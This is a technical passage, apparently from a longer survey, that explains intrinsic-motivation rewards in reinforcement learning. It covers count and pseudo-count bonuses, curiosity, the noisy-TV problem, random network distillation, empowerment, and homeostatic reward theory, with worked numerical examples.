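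The square root has a statistical basis, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than β/N can't guarantee nearly optimal behaviour within a reasonable number of steps, because it fades before the agent has seen enough.

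Counting breaks down on a video game screen, where the same picture hardly ever appears twice and N is nearly always zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, a program that learns how probable each picture is, given the pictures so far. If the model gives a picture probability ρ before seeing it and ρ′ straight afterwards, its pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

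If 2 of the first 100 pictures were the same, a model that simply counts gives that picture a probability of 0.02, which rises to 3/101 after one more sighting. The pseudo-count formula then returns exactly 2. A model that generalizes might also give 0.02 to a picture it has never seen, because it resembles familiar ones, and raise this to 0.03 after seeing it once. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, so the picture counts as fairly familiar. For a very strange picture, the probability might rise from 0.0001 to 0.005, which gives a pseudo-count of 0.02. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.036 for the familiar-looking picture and 0.29 for the strange one.

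The method needs a model that never lowers the probability of a picture it has just seen. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory also requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

Pseudo-counts became well known through their results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most published agents had averaged close to zero points. With a pseudo-count bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to find its way through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million frames. The bonus helped less on other games. Across 60 Atari games, a standard learner failed to do at least 50 per cent better than random play on 15, and adding the bonus reduced that number to 10.

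### Rewarding wrong predictions

An agent can also judge how unfamiliar something is by how badly it predicted it. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber's original formulation of artificial curiosity used the prediction error itself as the reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted the idea to agents that learn from images:

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

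φ(s′) is a list of numbers, or features, that describes the new situation. φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, made from the previous situation and the action. The double bars mean that one squares each difference and adds up the results, and η sets the scale. Suppose η is 1, the mouse predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the true features are (1, 0.5). The squared differences are 0.64 and 0.16, so the bonus is 0.4. Once the mouse has practised and predicts (0.9, 0.6), the bonus is 0.01.

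The choice of features matters because an agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues therefore took their features from a second network, trained to use the states before and after a step to guess which action the agent had taken. Training doesn't push this network to represent the leaves, because they don't help it identify the action. Agents with curiosity as their only reward crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros., and what they learned there helped them explore later levels faster.

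This filter may also remove too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that can affect the agent but that it can't control, such as a car someone else is driving. Representing the car does little to help the network guess the agent's actions, unless the car changes what those actions do.

### A television that shows noise

The best-known objection to prediction error is the noisy television. Suppose a television in the corridor turns white or black at random at each step, and the mouse's model codes white as 1 and black as 0. Nearby, a lamp always comes on when the mouse presses a switch, and the model codes the lit lamp as 1. At first, the model predicts 0.9 for the television and 0.2 for the lamp. Assume for simplicity that each look moves the prediction halfway to the best possible one, which is 0.5 for the television and 1 for the lamp.

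| Look | Television: average squared error | Television: fall in error | Lamp: squared error | Lamp: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | – | 0.64 | – |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Much later | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bonus is the prediction error, the mouse gets 0.25 every time it looks at the television, for the rest of its life, while the bonus for looking at the lamp soon falls to zero. The mouse therefore ends up watching noise. Bonuses based on visit counts don't necessarily help, because a screen of random dots shows a new picture each time, and each new picture counts as a new state.

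The columns for the fall in error show Schmidhuber's remedy, which Oudeyer and Kaplan later developed for robots. It rewards learning progress, the error before a new observation minus the error after it:

i = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

Both objects then give reward only until the mouse has learned what there is to learn. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first proposed solution to the problem, and it came soon after curiosity rewards were introduced.

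Schmidhuber's broader theory measures progress by compression, or how briefly the agent can record its experience. A record of 1,000 looks at a lamp takes 1,000 bits if the agent writes down "on" or "off" each time. If the agent notices that the lamp alternates, it can replace the record with a note of perhaps 20 bits, and the saving of 980 bits is the reward. The agent gets no reward from the random screen, because it can't shorten that record, and no further reward from a lamp it already understands.

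Learning progress is closely related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues define prediction gain as the logarithm of ρ′/ρ and prove that it is at most 1/N̂ for a well-behaved model. For the picture whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.03, the gain is 0.41 and 1/N̂ is 0.52. Kolter and Ng's result therefore implies that an agent explores too little if its bonus is based only on the next step's progress. Adding up all the progress the agent can expect in the future avoids this weakness but takes far more computation.

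Even the simple version is hard to compute, because an agent has to know how much each observation improved its model, and the errors it compares are noisy. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. Better hardware also wouldn't stop an agent that follows progress from giving up on something it could have learned later, which may happen because progress is zero for a subject that is still too hard, just as it is for noise.

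*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that agents can get stuck on noise in practice. The experiment placed a television in a 3D maze and let the agent control it. The features of Pathak and colleagues are meant to leave out noise the agent can't affect, but they included the television's picture because the agent's actions changed it. The agent could then earn reward by changing the picture, without getting anywhere in the maze.

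The other case occurred without a television, in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last move at random, which stops agents from memorizing a fixed sequence. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could never predict whether its next step would take it across, so it kept receiving the bonus there.

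### Predicting a random network

The second experiment comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which also proposed a different prediction problem. A neural network f with random, fixed weights turns each picture x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same list from the same picture, and the bonus is its error:

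i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose f turns a picture of a new room into (0.3, −1.2) and f̂ gives (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04. After more visits, f̂ might give (0.3, −1.1), and the bonus falls to 0.01. The outputs of f are arbitrary, but the error still shows how familiar a picture is, because networks make smaller errors on pictures that resemble those they were trained on.

The right answer for each picture never changes, so chance events in the game can't keep the error high, as they do when an agent predicts the next picture. The black-and-white screen has only two pictures, and f̂ soon learns the answers for both. But a screen of random dots always shows new pictures, and the bonus falls only if f̂ can generalize from old dots to new ones. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in a maze where the agent could watch a noisy television at any time. The random-network bonus was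 highest for watching the television. Agents with the bonus did better than those without it only when they also had a memory that reduced the reward for kinds of surprise they had met before, and the gain was moderate, 0.9 against 0.85.

The table gives average final scores from 2018 on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. PPO is the learning algorithm without a bonus, and the third column adds a bonus for errors in predicting what follows each action.

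| Game | Random-network bonus | PPO alone | Prediction-error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

As far as Burda and colleagues knew, their agent was the first to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Results on this game vary a great deal between runs because they depend heavily on early choices, such as which way the agent leaves the first room. When the researchers repeated one setting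 with ten random seeds instead of five, the results differed greatly.

The agent's failures were systematic. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and the explorer must open the two doors at the end to finish, so the agent has to leave two easy doors shut. Opening an easy door gives an immediate reward, while the bonus for saving a key is too small and too distant. The bonus works for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often stayed near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain unusual in the agent's experience.

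### Playing without a score

Curiosity can also be an agent's only reward. "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained agents on 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without rewarding them for the score or signaling when a game had ended. The researchers removed the end signal because it gives away part of the task. In some games, an agent scores well when its only reward is 1 point for each step it stays alive.

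The curious agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the features. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing all lives restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict easily, so it learns to keep the ball in play. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with only the random-network bonus did even better. One found 21 rooms, and four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700.

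Random play is a weak baseline, and curiosity can do worse than that on some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents succeed on other games because designers arrange novelty to lead players onwards. If so, the results reflect the design of the games as much as the value of curiosity. Novelty might lead to useful behavior much less often in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

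When an agent learns from both curiosity and a game's score, the designer has to decide whether future reward should still count after a game over. If a game over cuts off all future reward, a curious agent will avoid a risky jump into a secret room, even though dying only means replaying familiar early rooms. If future reward continues after a game over, the agent can collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. In their random-network experiments, Burda and colleagues let the curiosity return continue past the end of a game but cut off the score return there. The agent learned a separate value estimate for each and added the two to choose its actions.

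### Exploration research in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work repairs the 2018 random network distillation bonus. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two serious drawbacks. The bonus depends on how the designer sets up the random network, and it fades once the learning network has adapted well enough. A designer wants the bonus to fade when the agent has explored everything, but not when the learning network has merely become good at guessing the random network's output for states the agent hasn't visited.

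Another weakness is that the target numbers are random, so two equally new pictures can begin with very different errors. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the bonus more consistent by drawing each target from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and using statistics of these draws. This allows a more exact analysis of how the bonus shrinks with experience, but the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. In practice, a neural network tends to give similar states similar distributions.

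Other methods use a language model's knowledge of the world to judge what is interesting. Some systems in the survey by Yu and colleagues have a language model compare descriptions of two events in a game, then convert its preferences into an intrinsic reward. Others have it suggest goals suited to the agent's situation. A model trained on text about keys and doors can rate finding a key above seeing a new pattern on a wall, a distinction that counts and prediction errors cannot make. But the reward then depends on people, because the model learned its preferences from their writing.

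The old bonuses remain weak baselines even on small problems. In Metoyer's (2026) grid puzzles, agents given a novelty bonus never reliably solved the puzzle held out from the search. No bonus has become standard, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that every reward based on information can trap an agent in its own way.

### Rewarding control

One of the rewards Belikov analyses is empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next:

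𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is large if many different next situations S′ are possible. The second is large if the next situation stays uncertain even when one knows the action A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the state and not on how the agent currently behaves.

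An agent on an open grid square with four reliable moves can bring about four different outcomes, which gives 2 bits. The mouse in its corridor has two moves, which gives 1 bit. A television showing random pictures adds nothing, because knowing what the mouse did doesn't help predict the picture.

To turn this into a reward, a designer can use a network like the one that guesses actions for Pathak and colleagues. Their method uses it to find features, whereas here the quality of the guess is itself the reward:

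i = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

q is the probability that the network assigns to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent picks among four moves at random and the network can always tell which one it picked, the reward is 0 + 2 = 2 bits. If the moves have no visible effect, q stays at one quarter and the reward is 0.

An agent rewarded for empowerment can also get stuck on a television, because a set with eight channels and a reliable remote control offers 3 bits at every step, more than the open square. Belikov compares such an agent to people who can't put down a video game. Two agents that send each other messages and answer predictably can also earn full reward without saying anything useful.

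Belikov doubts that a better formula can solve this, because people who love games also stop to eat. He proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy and making their movements unreliable when it runs low. An exhausted agent has less control, so a reward for control gives it a reason to leave the toy and recharge. So far this is a plan for experiments. It would also move part of the solution from the reward to the environment, where a designer has to decide how scarce energy should be.

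### Learning skills from intrinsic reward

Rewards for control fit with Robert White's idea that animals seek competence. Singh and colleagues tried to build competence directly in their 2004 paper. Their agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and music is playing. Making it cry out from scratch takes 14 actions, because the agent needs the light on to find the block that starts the music, then has to turn the light off before ringing the bell.

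The first time the agent causes a particular change in light or sound, it starts learning a skill for causing that change again. Such a skill, called an option, consists of a policy, the set of states in which the agent can start the skill, and a rule for when to stop. The agent gets a bonus for changes it predicts badly, so it keeps practising until its predictions improve, and then turns to something else.

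The bonus affects only the agent's choice of what to do next. The agent learns each skill separately, from a fixed value for reaching that skill's goal. So when the bonus for the light switch fades, the agent keeps the skill and can still use "turn on the light" as a single action on the way to turning on the music. Once it had learned the simpler skills, it learned fairly quickly to make the monkey cry, which came last. In a task that rewarded only the monkey's cry, an agent with the bonus learned much faster than one without it, averaged over 100 repetitions.

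The designers chose light and sound as the interesting events and built a room whose toys depend on one another. The bonus is also a form of prediction error, so a lamp that flickered on its own at random, one step in ten, would keep giving the agent nine tenths of the maximum bonus for each flicker, as the television does. Later methods of skill discovery need no list of interesting events. They give the agent a random label and reward it if a network can identify the label from its behaviour. To earn the reward, the agent has to behave in visibly different ways under different labels, though nothing ensures that the differences are useful.

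### Choosing one's own goals

In the playroom, the events that start a skill are fixed in advance. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that create their own goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how such an agent should choose its goals.

In his framework, an agent picks a goal state and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches it. A "subjective function", which depends on the agent's own condition, ranks the possible goals. Gershman's candidate is the expected sum of future prediction errors about reward, with later errors discounted. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and leave

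U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. If γ is 0.9 and the run ends at the goal, a square three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 to a mouse that goes straight there. If the mouse has rarely been that way and estimates the value at 0.2, U is 0.73 − 0.2 = 0.53. The crumb's square is one step away and worth 0.9, which the mouse already knows, so U is 0. A square behind a wall is worth 0, and if the mouse knows this, U is again 0. The mouse therefore chooses the square three steps away, which it can reach but hasn't yet mastered.

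Subtracting V̂ does not change the best route to a fixed goal. It matters when the agent compares goals, because each has a different V̂. This matches how children play. In one study that Gershman describes, children asked to fetch stickers from the end of a spiral on the floor walked straight to them, while most children asked to play followed the spiral. Those who followed the spiral had changed the goal but still pursued it efficiently.

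Gershman wants a subjective function to lead the agent through many goals, favour those within reach, reuse computations the agent already makes, and not depend on details such as whether hunger counts as part of the state. It should also keep the agent from deceiving itself. An agent that sets its own rewards could assign a high reward to every state, but it would then also expect a high reward in every state, and its prediction errors would vanish.

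Any learner that trains on a signal it produces itself would risk self-deception. For example, rewarding a language model for confidence in its own answers would help if confidence and correctness were correlated at the start, since the model would learn to prefer its sounder lines of reasoning. But the model could also raise its reward by becoming more confident in wrong answers, and the signal would not distinguish this from real improvement.

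The proposal has gaps, and Gershman says that it is not yet a practical algorithm. The agent has to predict U before it tries a goal, but it knows only V̂, not V. To predict a pleasant surprise, it needs a second source of knowledge about where its estimates are too low. Another problem is that if the agent is too optimistic about a goal, U is negative, so the agent will avoid finding out. Gershman counts this in the theory's favour as an account of people, citing those at risk of Huntington's disease who underestimate their risk and avoid the test. It would be a serious fault in a robot that had overestimated the strength of a bridge, because the robot would avoid checking.

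### What makes a bonus good

One standard, from the optimal reward problem, is that a bonus is good if it helps the agent do better on some outside objective, such as meals eaten or offspring. Singh and colleagues used search to find a reward for neglected actions that meets this standard in the Foraging world. Lopes and Montesano apply the same standard to a young learner with no task. They call its activity "learning for the sake of learning" but justify it as preparation for a large range of later problems.

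On the other view, learning progress is worth pursuing in itself, even if the patterns a curious agent finds never help it survive. Gershman leans this way when he suggests that the search for a single ultimate objective may be misguided, and he remarks that appealing to natural selection does little to explain how intelligent behaviour works. He also notes that the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues aren't truly subjective, because the task score still determines which ones are kept.

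The two views differ on an agent that spends its life learning endless trivia, such as the exact pattern of cracks in each paving stone of a city. Its predictions improve every day, so it never stops making learning progress. The bonus has failed if we judge it by an outside objective, but it has succeeded completely if learning progress is valuable in itself. One could avoid the second conclusion by adding that some knowledge matters more, but then deciding what is worth learning requires a standard other than the agent's progress.

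Researchers mostly judge agents by a standard outside the agents' own reward, even in work on pure curiosity. Burda and colleagues hid the score from their agents and then used it to evaluate them, though they admitted it is only a proxy for exploration. Gershman also appeals to something beyond the agent's own reward. He wants agents to pursue many goals partly because general intelligence seems to require it, and he expects evolution to remove animals that enjoy falling off cliffs.

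Evidence about people can't settle the question either. Several studies found that people choose tasks on which they are improving over tasks that are too easy or too hard. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) warns that controlled experiments introduce other motives that are hard to separate from curiosity. Even without that problem, the results would show only that people like to make progress. Evolution could have given them that taste because it was usually useful, as it did with the taste for sugar.

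## Reward computed from bodily needs

The reward for food depends on the condition of the animal's body, unlike an exploration bonus, which depends on what an agent already knows. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned Hull's idea that relieving a need is rewarding into a formula that a learning agent can use.

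### From a need to a reward signal

The theory describes the body by a list of variables, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. H is the list of their current levels, and H* is the list of their setpoints, the levels at which the body tries to hold them. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the variables, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. A meal or a drink changes the variables by an amount K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

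r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a mouse has setpoints of 10 for both energy and water, n is 4, m is 2, and a food pellet adds 2 to the mouse's energy.

| Energy | Water | Drive before the pellet | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 8 | 6 | 16.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

The pellet is worth three times as much to the hungriest mouse as to a slightly hungry one. It has negative value for a mouse that is already full, because it pushes energy past the setpoint. The last mouse is as hungry as the second but also very thirsty, so food barely reduces its drive.

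Keramati and Gutkin show that these effects hold generally below the setpoint if n > m > 1. Animals show similar effects. Hungrier rats press a lever more times for a pellet before giving up, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Kanagawa and Doya's evolved rewards lacked this sensitivity to hunger.

Under the same conditions, the theory predicts that animals avoid risk. For the mouse with an energy of 6, a guaranteed pellet gives a reward of 12. A coin toss between two pellets and none provides the same amount of food on average, but its reward is either 16 or 0, which averages 8.

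### Maximizing reward and staying near the setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes its discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviation from the setpoints. The proof needs only some rearranging. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps, the return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

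G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second bracket is the discounted sum of deviations. The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can raise its return only by making that sum smaller.

If γ is 1, the second part is zero. Suppose one mouse with a drive of 16 eats at once, and its drive falls to 4 and then to 0. Another mouse with the same drive first runs about until its drive rises to 36, then eats, and its drive falls to 4 and then to 0. With γ at 0.9, the first mouse has a return of 15.6 and the second a return of 12.04. Without discounting, both have a return of 16, so the second mouse has no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount future rewards.

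This reason applies only if the reward is the change in drive. An animal that received −D at every step would prefer the direct route even without discounting, since the drives along it add up to 4, compared with 40 along the other route. One of the article's reviewers, whose comments *eLife* published, thought it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is uncertain. In their reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

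The theorem is closely related to the reward shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. If the potential of a state is −D, their method gives a reward of D₀ − γD₁ for the first step, and all the later drives cancel in the discounted sum. Keramati and Gutkin leave out that γ, which is equivalent to penalizing the animal by (1 − γ)D at every step for being away from its setpoints. Their proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint, but a living animal never stays there for long because it keeps burning energy. If a path stops elsewhere after w steps, the return is lower by a further γʷ times the final drive, which is negligible on long paths.

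Another reviewer pointed out that the proof holds only within the theory, because its definition of reward already assumes that relief is rewarding. The theorem therefore can't show that animals seek stability, but it does show that an ordinary learning algorithm given this reward will pursue stability over many steps, including by accepting a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

The same reviewers asked how an animal could learn to avoid fatal conditions, since a body that reaches 45°C can't recover and learn from the experience. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation of a single variable with a setpoint of 0. Agents started at 30 with no prior knowledge and moved the variable up or down by one unit per trial. Such an agent rarely takes many steps in the same direction, and when it returns to a level, it is less likely to repeat a step that increased its drive. One agent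 never went beyond 40 in a million trials, but the furthest of 100,000 agents reached 61. No agent in the simulation could die, and if 50 had been fatal, learning alone would not have saved all of them.

### Behaviour before the need and without the relief

Animals sometimes act before they have a need, which is hard to explain if a present deficit is what motivates them. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980), rats received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

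In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that sees the cue can either start warming itself or do nothing. Warming pushes the temperature slightly too high at first but makes the later drop smaller, so it leads to a higher return and the agent learns to do it. One reviewer thought this merely reinvented incentive salience, a theory in which an animal's present need multiplies the learned value of a cue. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the rats' temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so the rats had no present need that could multiply the cue's value.

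Hull's theory also couldn't easily explain why food injected into a vein relieves hunger but doesn't reward the animal. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of K based on taste and smell, while the real K determines the body's condition. This separates reward from satiety and explains how food can be rewarding immediately, long before digestion relieves any need.

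David McFarland's (1969) experiment with thirsty pigeons supports the separation. The pigeons first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly to the stomachs of the other. The first group learned to peck the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst fell, while the second group never learned to peck it. When McFarland divided the water between the two routes, the pigeons stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. The simulated agents behaved the same way.

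The fit is less impressive than it looks because Keramati and Gutkin chose different parameters for the rats and the pigeons. Within each data set, however, they used the first part to choose the parameters and then predicted the rest.

### Overeating, addiction and danger

*eLife* first rejected the article, partly because its editors thought that obesity and drug-taking contradicted the theory. Keramati and Gutkin then added a term T to the reward for very palatable food:

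r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In the example, if T is 8, a pellet gives a full mouse −4 + 8 = 4, so it keeps eating. Once its energy reaches 12, a pellet gives −12 + 8 = −4, so the mouse stops. It behaves as though its setpoint had risen from 10 to 12. In the paper's simulation, agents with palatable food also ate more and ended up above their setpoint.

This describes overeating but doesn't derive it from a need, because T is a reward for taste that the designers added to the formula. By adding it, they concede much of what Hull's critics claimed. For saccharin, which has no calories, Keramati and Gutkin instead suggest that the sweet taste leads the animal to overestimate K. An animal that keeps learning should eventually correct that estimate, and they cite an experiment by Beeler and colleagues (2012) in which taste without nutrition did not stay rewarding.

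They suggest that in addiction, repeated use could raise the setpoint. A dose that once overshot the setpoint would then only bring the user back to normal, and going without would leave a deficit. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) developed this line of work into a theory of cocaine use. But if setpoints can move, the theory also needs a rule for how they move. Without one, it can accommodate almost any pattern of drug use.

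The drive formula can favour the wrong option when an animal must take a risk to survive. Some birds take greater risks when foraging at dusk, because they will die overnight unless they have stored enough energy. Suppose a bird needs 4 more units to survive and can have either a certain 2 units or an even chance of 4. With n at 4 and m at 2, the formula gives the certain option a reward of 12 and the gamble an average of 8, even though the bird will die if it takes the certain option. Changing the shape of the drive, for example by making m larger than n, would favour the gamble, but then the formula would no longer predict caution in ordinary circumstances.

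Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a drive is more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximize, because bodily variables have lethal limits. This fits the birds' behavior better than a smooth distance does. The birds can't have learned their preference from dying overnight, so it is presumably at least partly inherited.

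Keramati and Gutkin accept some exceptions, such as a parent sacrificing itself for its young, because they see bodily stability as only a means to reproduction. They also leave out the rewards of company and novelty, for which they know of no regulatory system. Their account therefore excludes most of the behaviour that led psychologists to propose intrinsic motivation.

### Setpoints for goals that people learn

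In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to some of these cases by arguing that people form new setpoints during their lives for matters such as financial security, social status and moral worth. Reward is again the reduction in distance between the current state and the desired one. Like thirst, these states can also drift without any action, as when unpaid credit card debt grows.

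Their example is a student choosing a career. An agent that planned by maximizing reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. The student instead decides to become a lawyer, and each step toward that goal, such as passing an exam, is then rewarding. This makes planning easier but doesn't explain why she chose law. Gershman's proposal, in which an agent ranks its possible goals, addresses that choice.

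Taxi drivers' working hours are evidence that people sometimes have such targets. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study in which drivers tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount, then went home even when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible for the hours worked would work longer on good days. Without such evidence, a theory that allows a setpoint for any goal risks merely renaming behaviour, as Harlow's manipulation drive did.

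Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019), in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people's brains while they filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Payment depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants weighed the size of the offers and the imbalance in their zoo about equally. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals.

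The study shows that people can track a distance of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they do so when nobody pays them to keep two things in balance. Juechems and Summerfield note another limit, that both animals were ultimately converted into money. They also accept that people do some things only because they like them, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

### Later tests in brains and machines

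Simpler models multiply the size of a reward by the animal's hunger, so a meal twice as large is always worth twice as much. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a meal's value rises with its size, levels off, and then falls once the meal overshoots the setpoint. They also predict that an animal offered one outcome that relieves a need and another that worsens it will take the relief first.

Later work has focused on how the brain might carry out the calculation. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt and reports that it can account for how dopamine responses depend on both the need for sodium and the taste. This case is difficult because the same mouthful has to produce different signals depending on the body's state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*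 extends the theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's condition.

Researchers have also used this reward to train artificial agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with neural networks to study eating over long periods, and treats the processes inside the agent's body as part of its environment. Such simulations can show what behavior the formula produces, but not that animals use it.

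Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used homeostasis to design rewards for programs that choose treatments in intensive care. A language model selected the important measurements, which doctors then checked, and wrote functions Φ that score how close a patient is to a stable condition. The reward is

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

C(a) is the cost of a treatment, which discourages unnecessary intervention, and λ sets its weight. Xu and colleagues tested the method on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving dialysis. The resulting policies scored 77.3, 66.7 and 60.3 per cent higher, respectively, than the clinicians' decisions. These are statistical estimates from past records, and no patient received treatment chosen by the policies.

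This formula includes the γ that Keramati and Gutkin leave out. If the program discounts at the same rate, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, and the return depends only on the patient's first and last condition, apart from treatment costs. The program would get the same return for a patient who was unstable for two days as for one who was stable throughout, if both started and ended in the same condition. Under Keramati and Gutkin's version, the two days of instability would lower the return.

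### Where the setpoints come from

The theory explains much of how reward arises within a lifetime. Evolution has to supply the setpoints, the shape of the drive, and some means of judging from taste what a food will do to the body. The reward signal follows from these, so evolution doesn't have to specify the value of every food at every level of hunger. But those three starting points still need an explanation.

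Keramati and Gutkin treat H*, n and m as free parameters that evolution sets. They link them to the conditions in which members of a species are usually found:

p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H))

p(H) is the probability of finding an animal in condition H. In the mouse example, a drive of 4 would be about 2 per cent as common as a drive of 0, so the setpoint is simply the most common condition. This lets a biologist estimate a drive from measurements of healthy animals, but it doesn't explain why that condition is the common one. Animals spend most of their time near their setpoints partly because their drives keep them there.

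Some researchers doubt that the body stores setpoints. On their "settling point" view, body weight stays steady because opposing processes, such as eating and burning energy, balance each other. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a balance can be described as a setpoint with a drive around it, so their mathematics still applies. If so, a setpoint may come from whatever produced the balancing processes, and no single gene or brain cell needs to encode a target.

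Hamidi and Deacon point out that homeostatic theories leave the origin of setpoints and drive functions to evolution. They want to trace it further back, to the physical conditions that made living, self-maintaining things possible. Evolution is enough to explain why a mouse has one setpoint rather than another, since mice that defended a fatal temperature left no descendants. It also explains why animals don't always defend their setpoints, as when a parent starves to feed its young. The setpoints in Xu and colleagues' program came from medical knowledge about which measurements indicate recovery, and people had to decide that recovery was the goal.

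## Whether one reward number can stand for several evolved drives

Keramati and Gutkin's drive function combines hunger, thirst and other needs into a single distance, so that one reward signal can serve them all. This could be a mistake in three ways. An animal's goals might have a structure that no single number can express. A single number might express them but be hard to learn from. Or brains might use several signals, even if an engineer could build an agent that needed only one.

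### Five conditions on a goal

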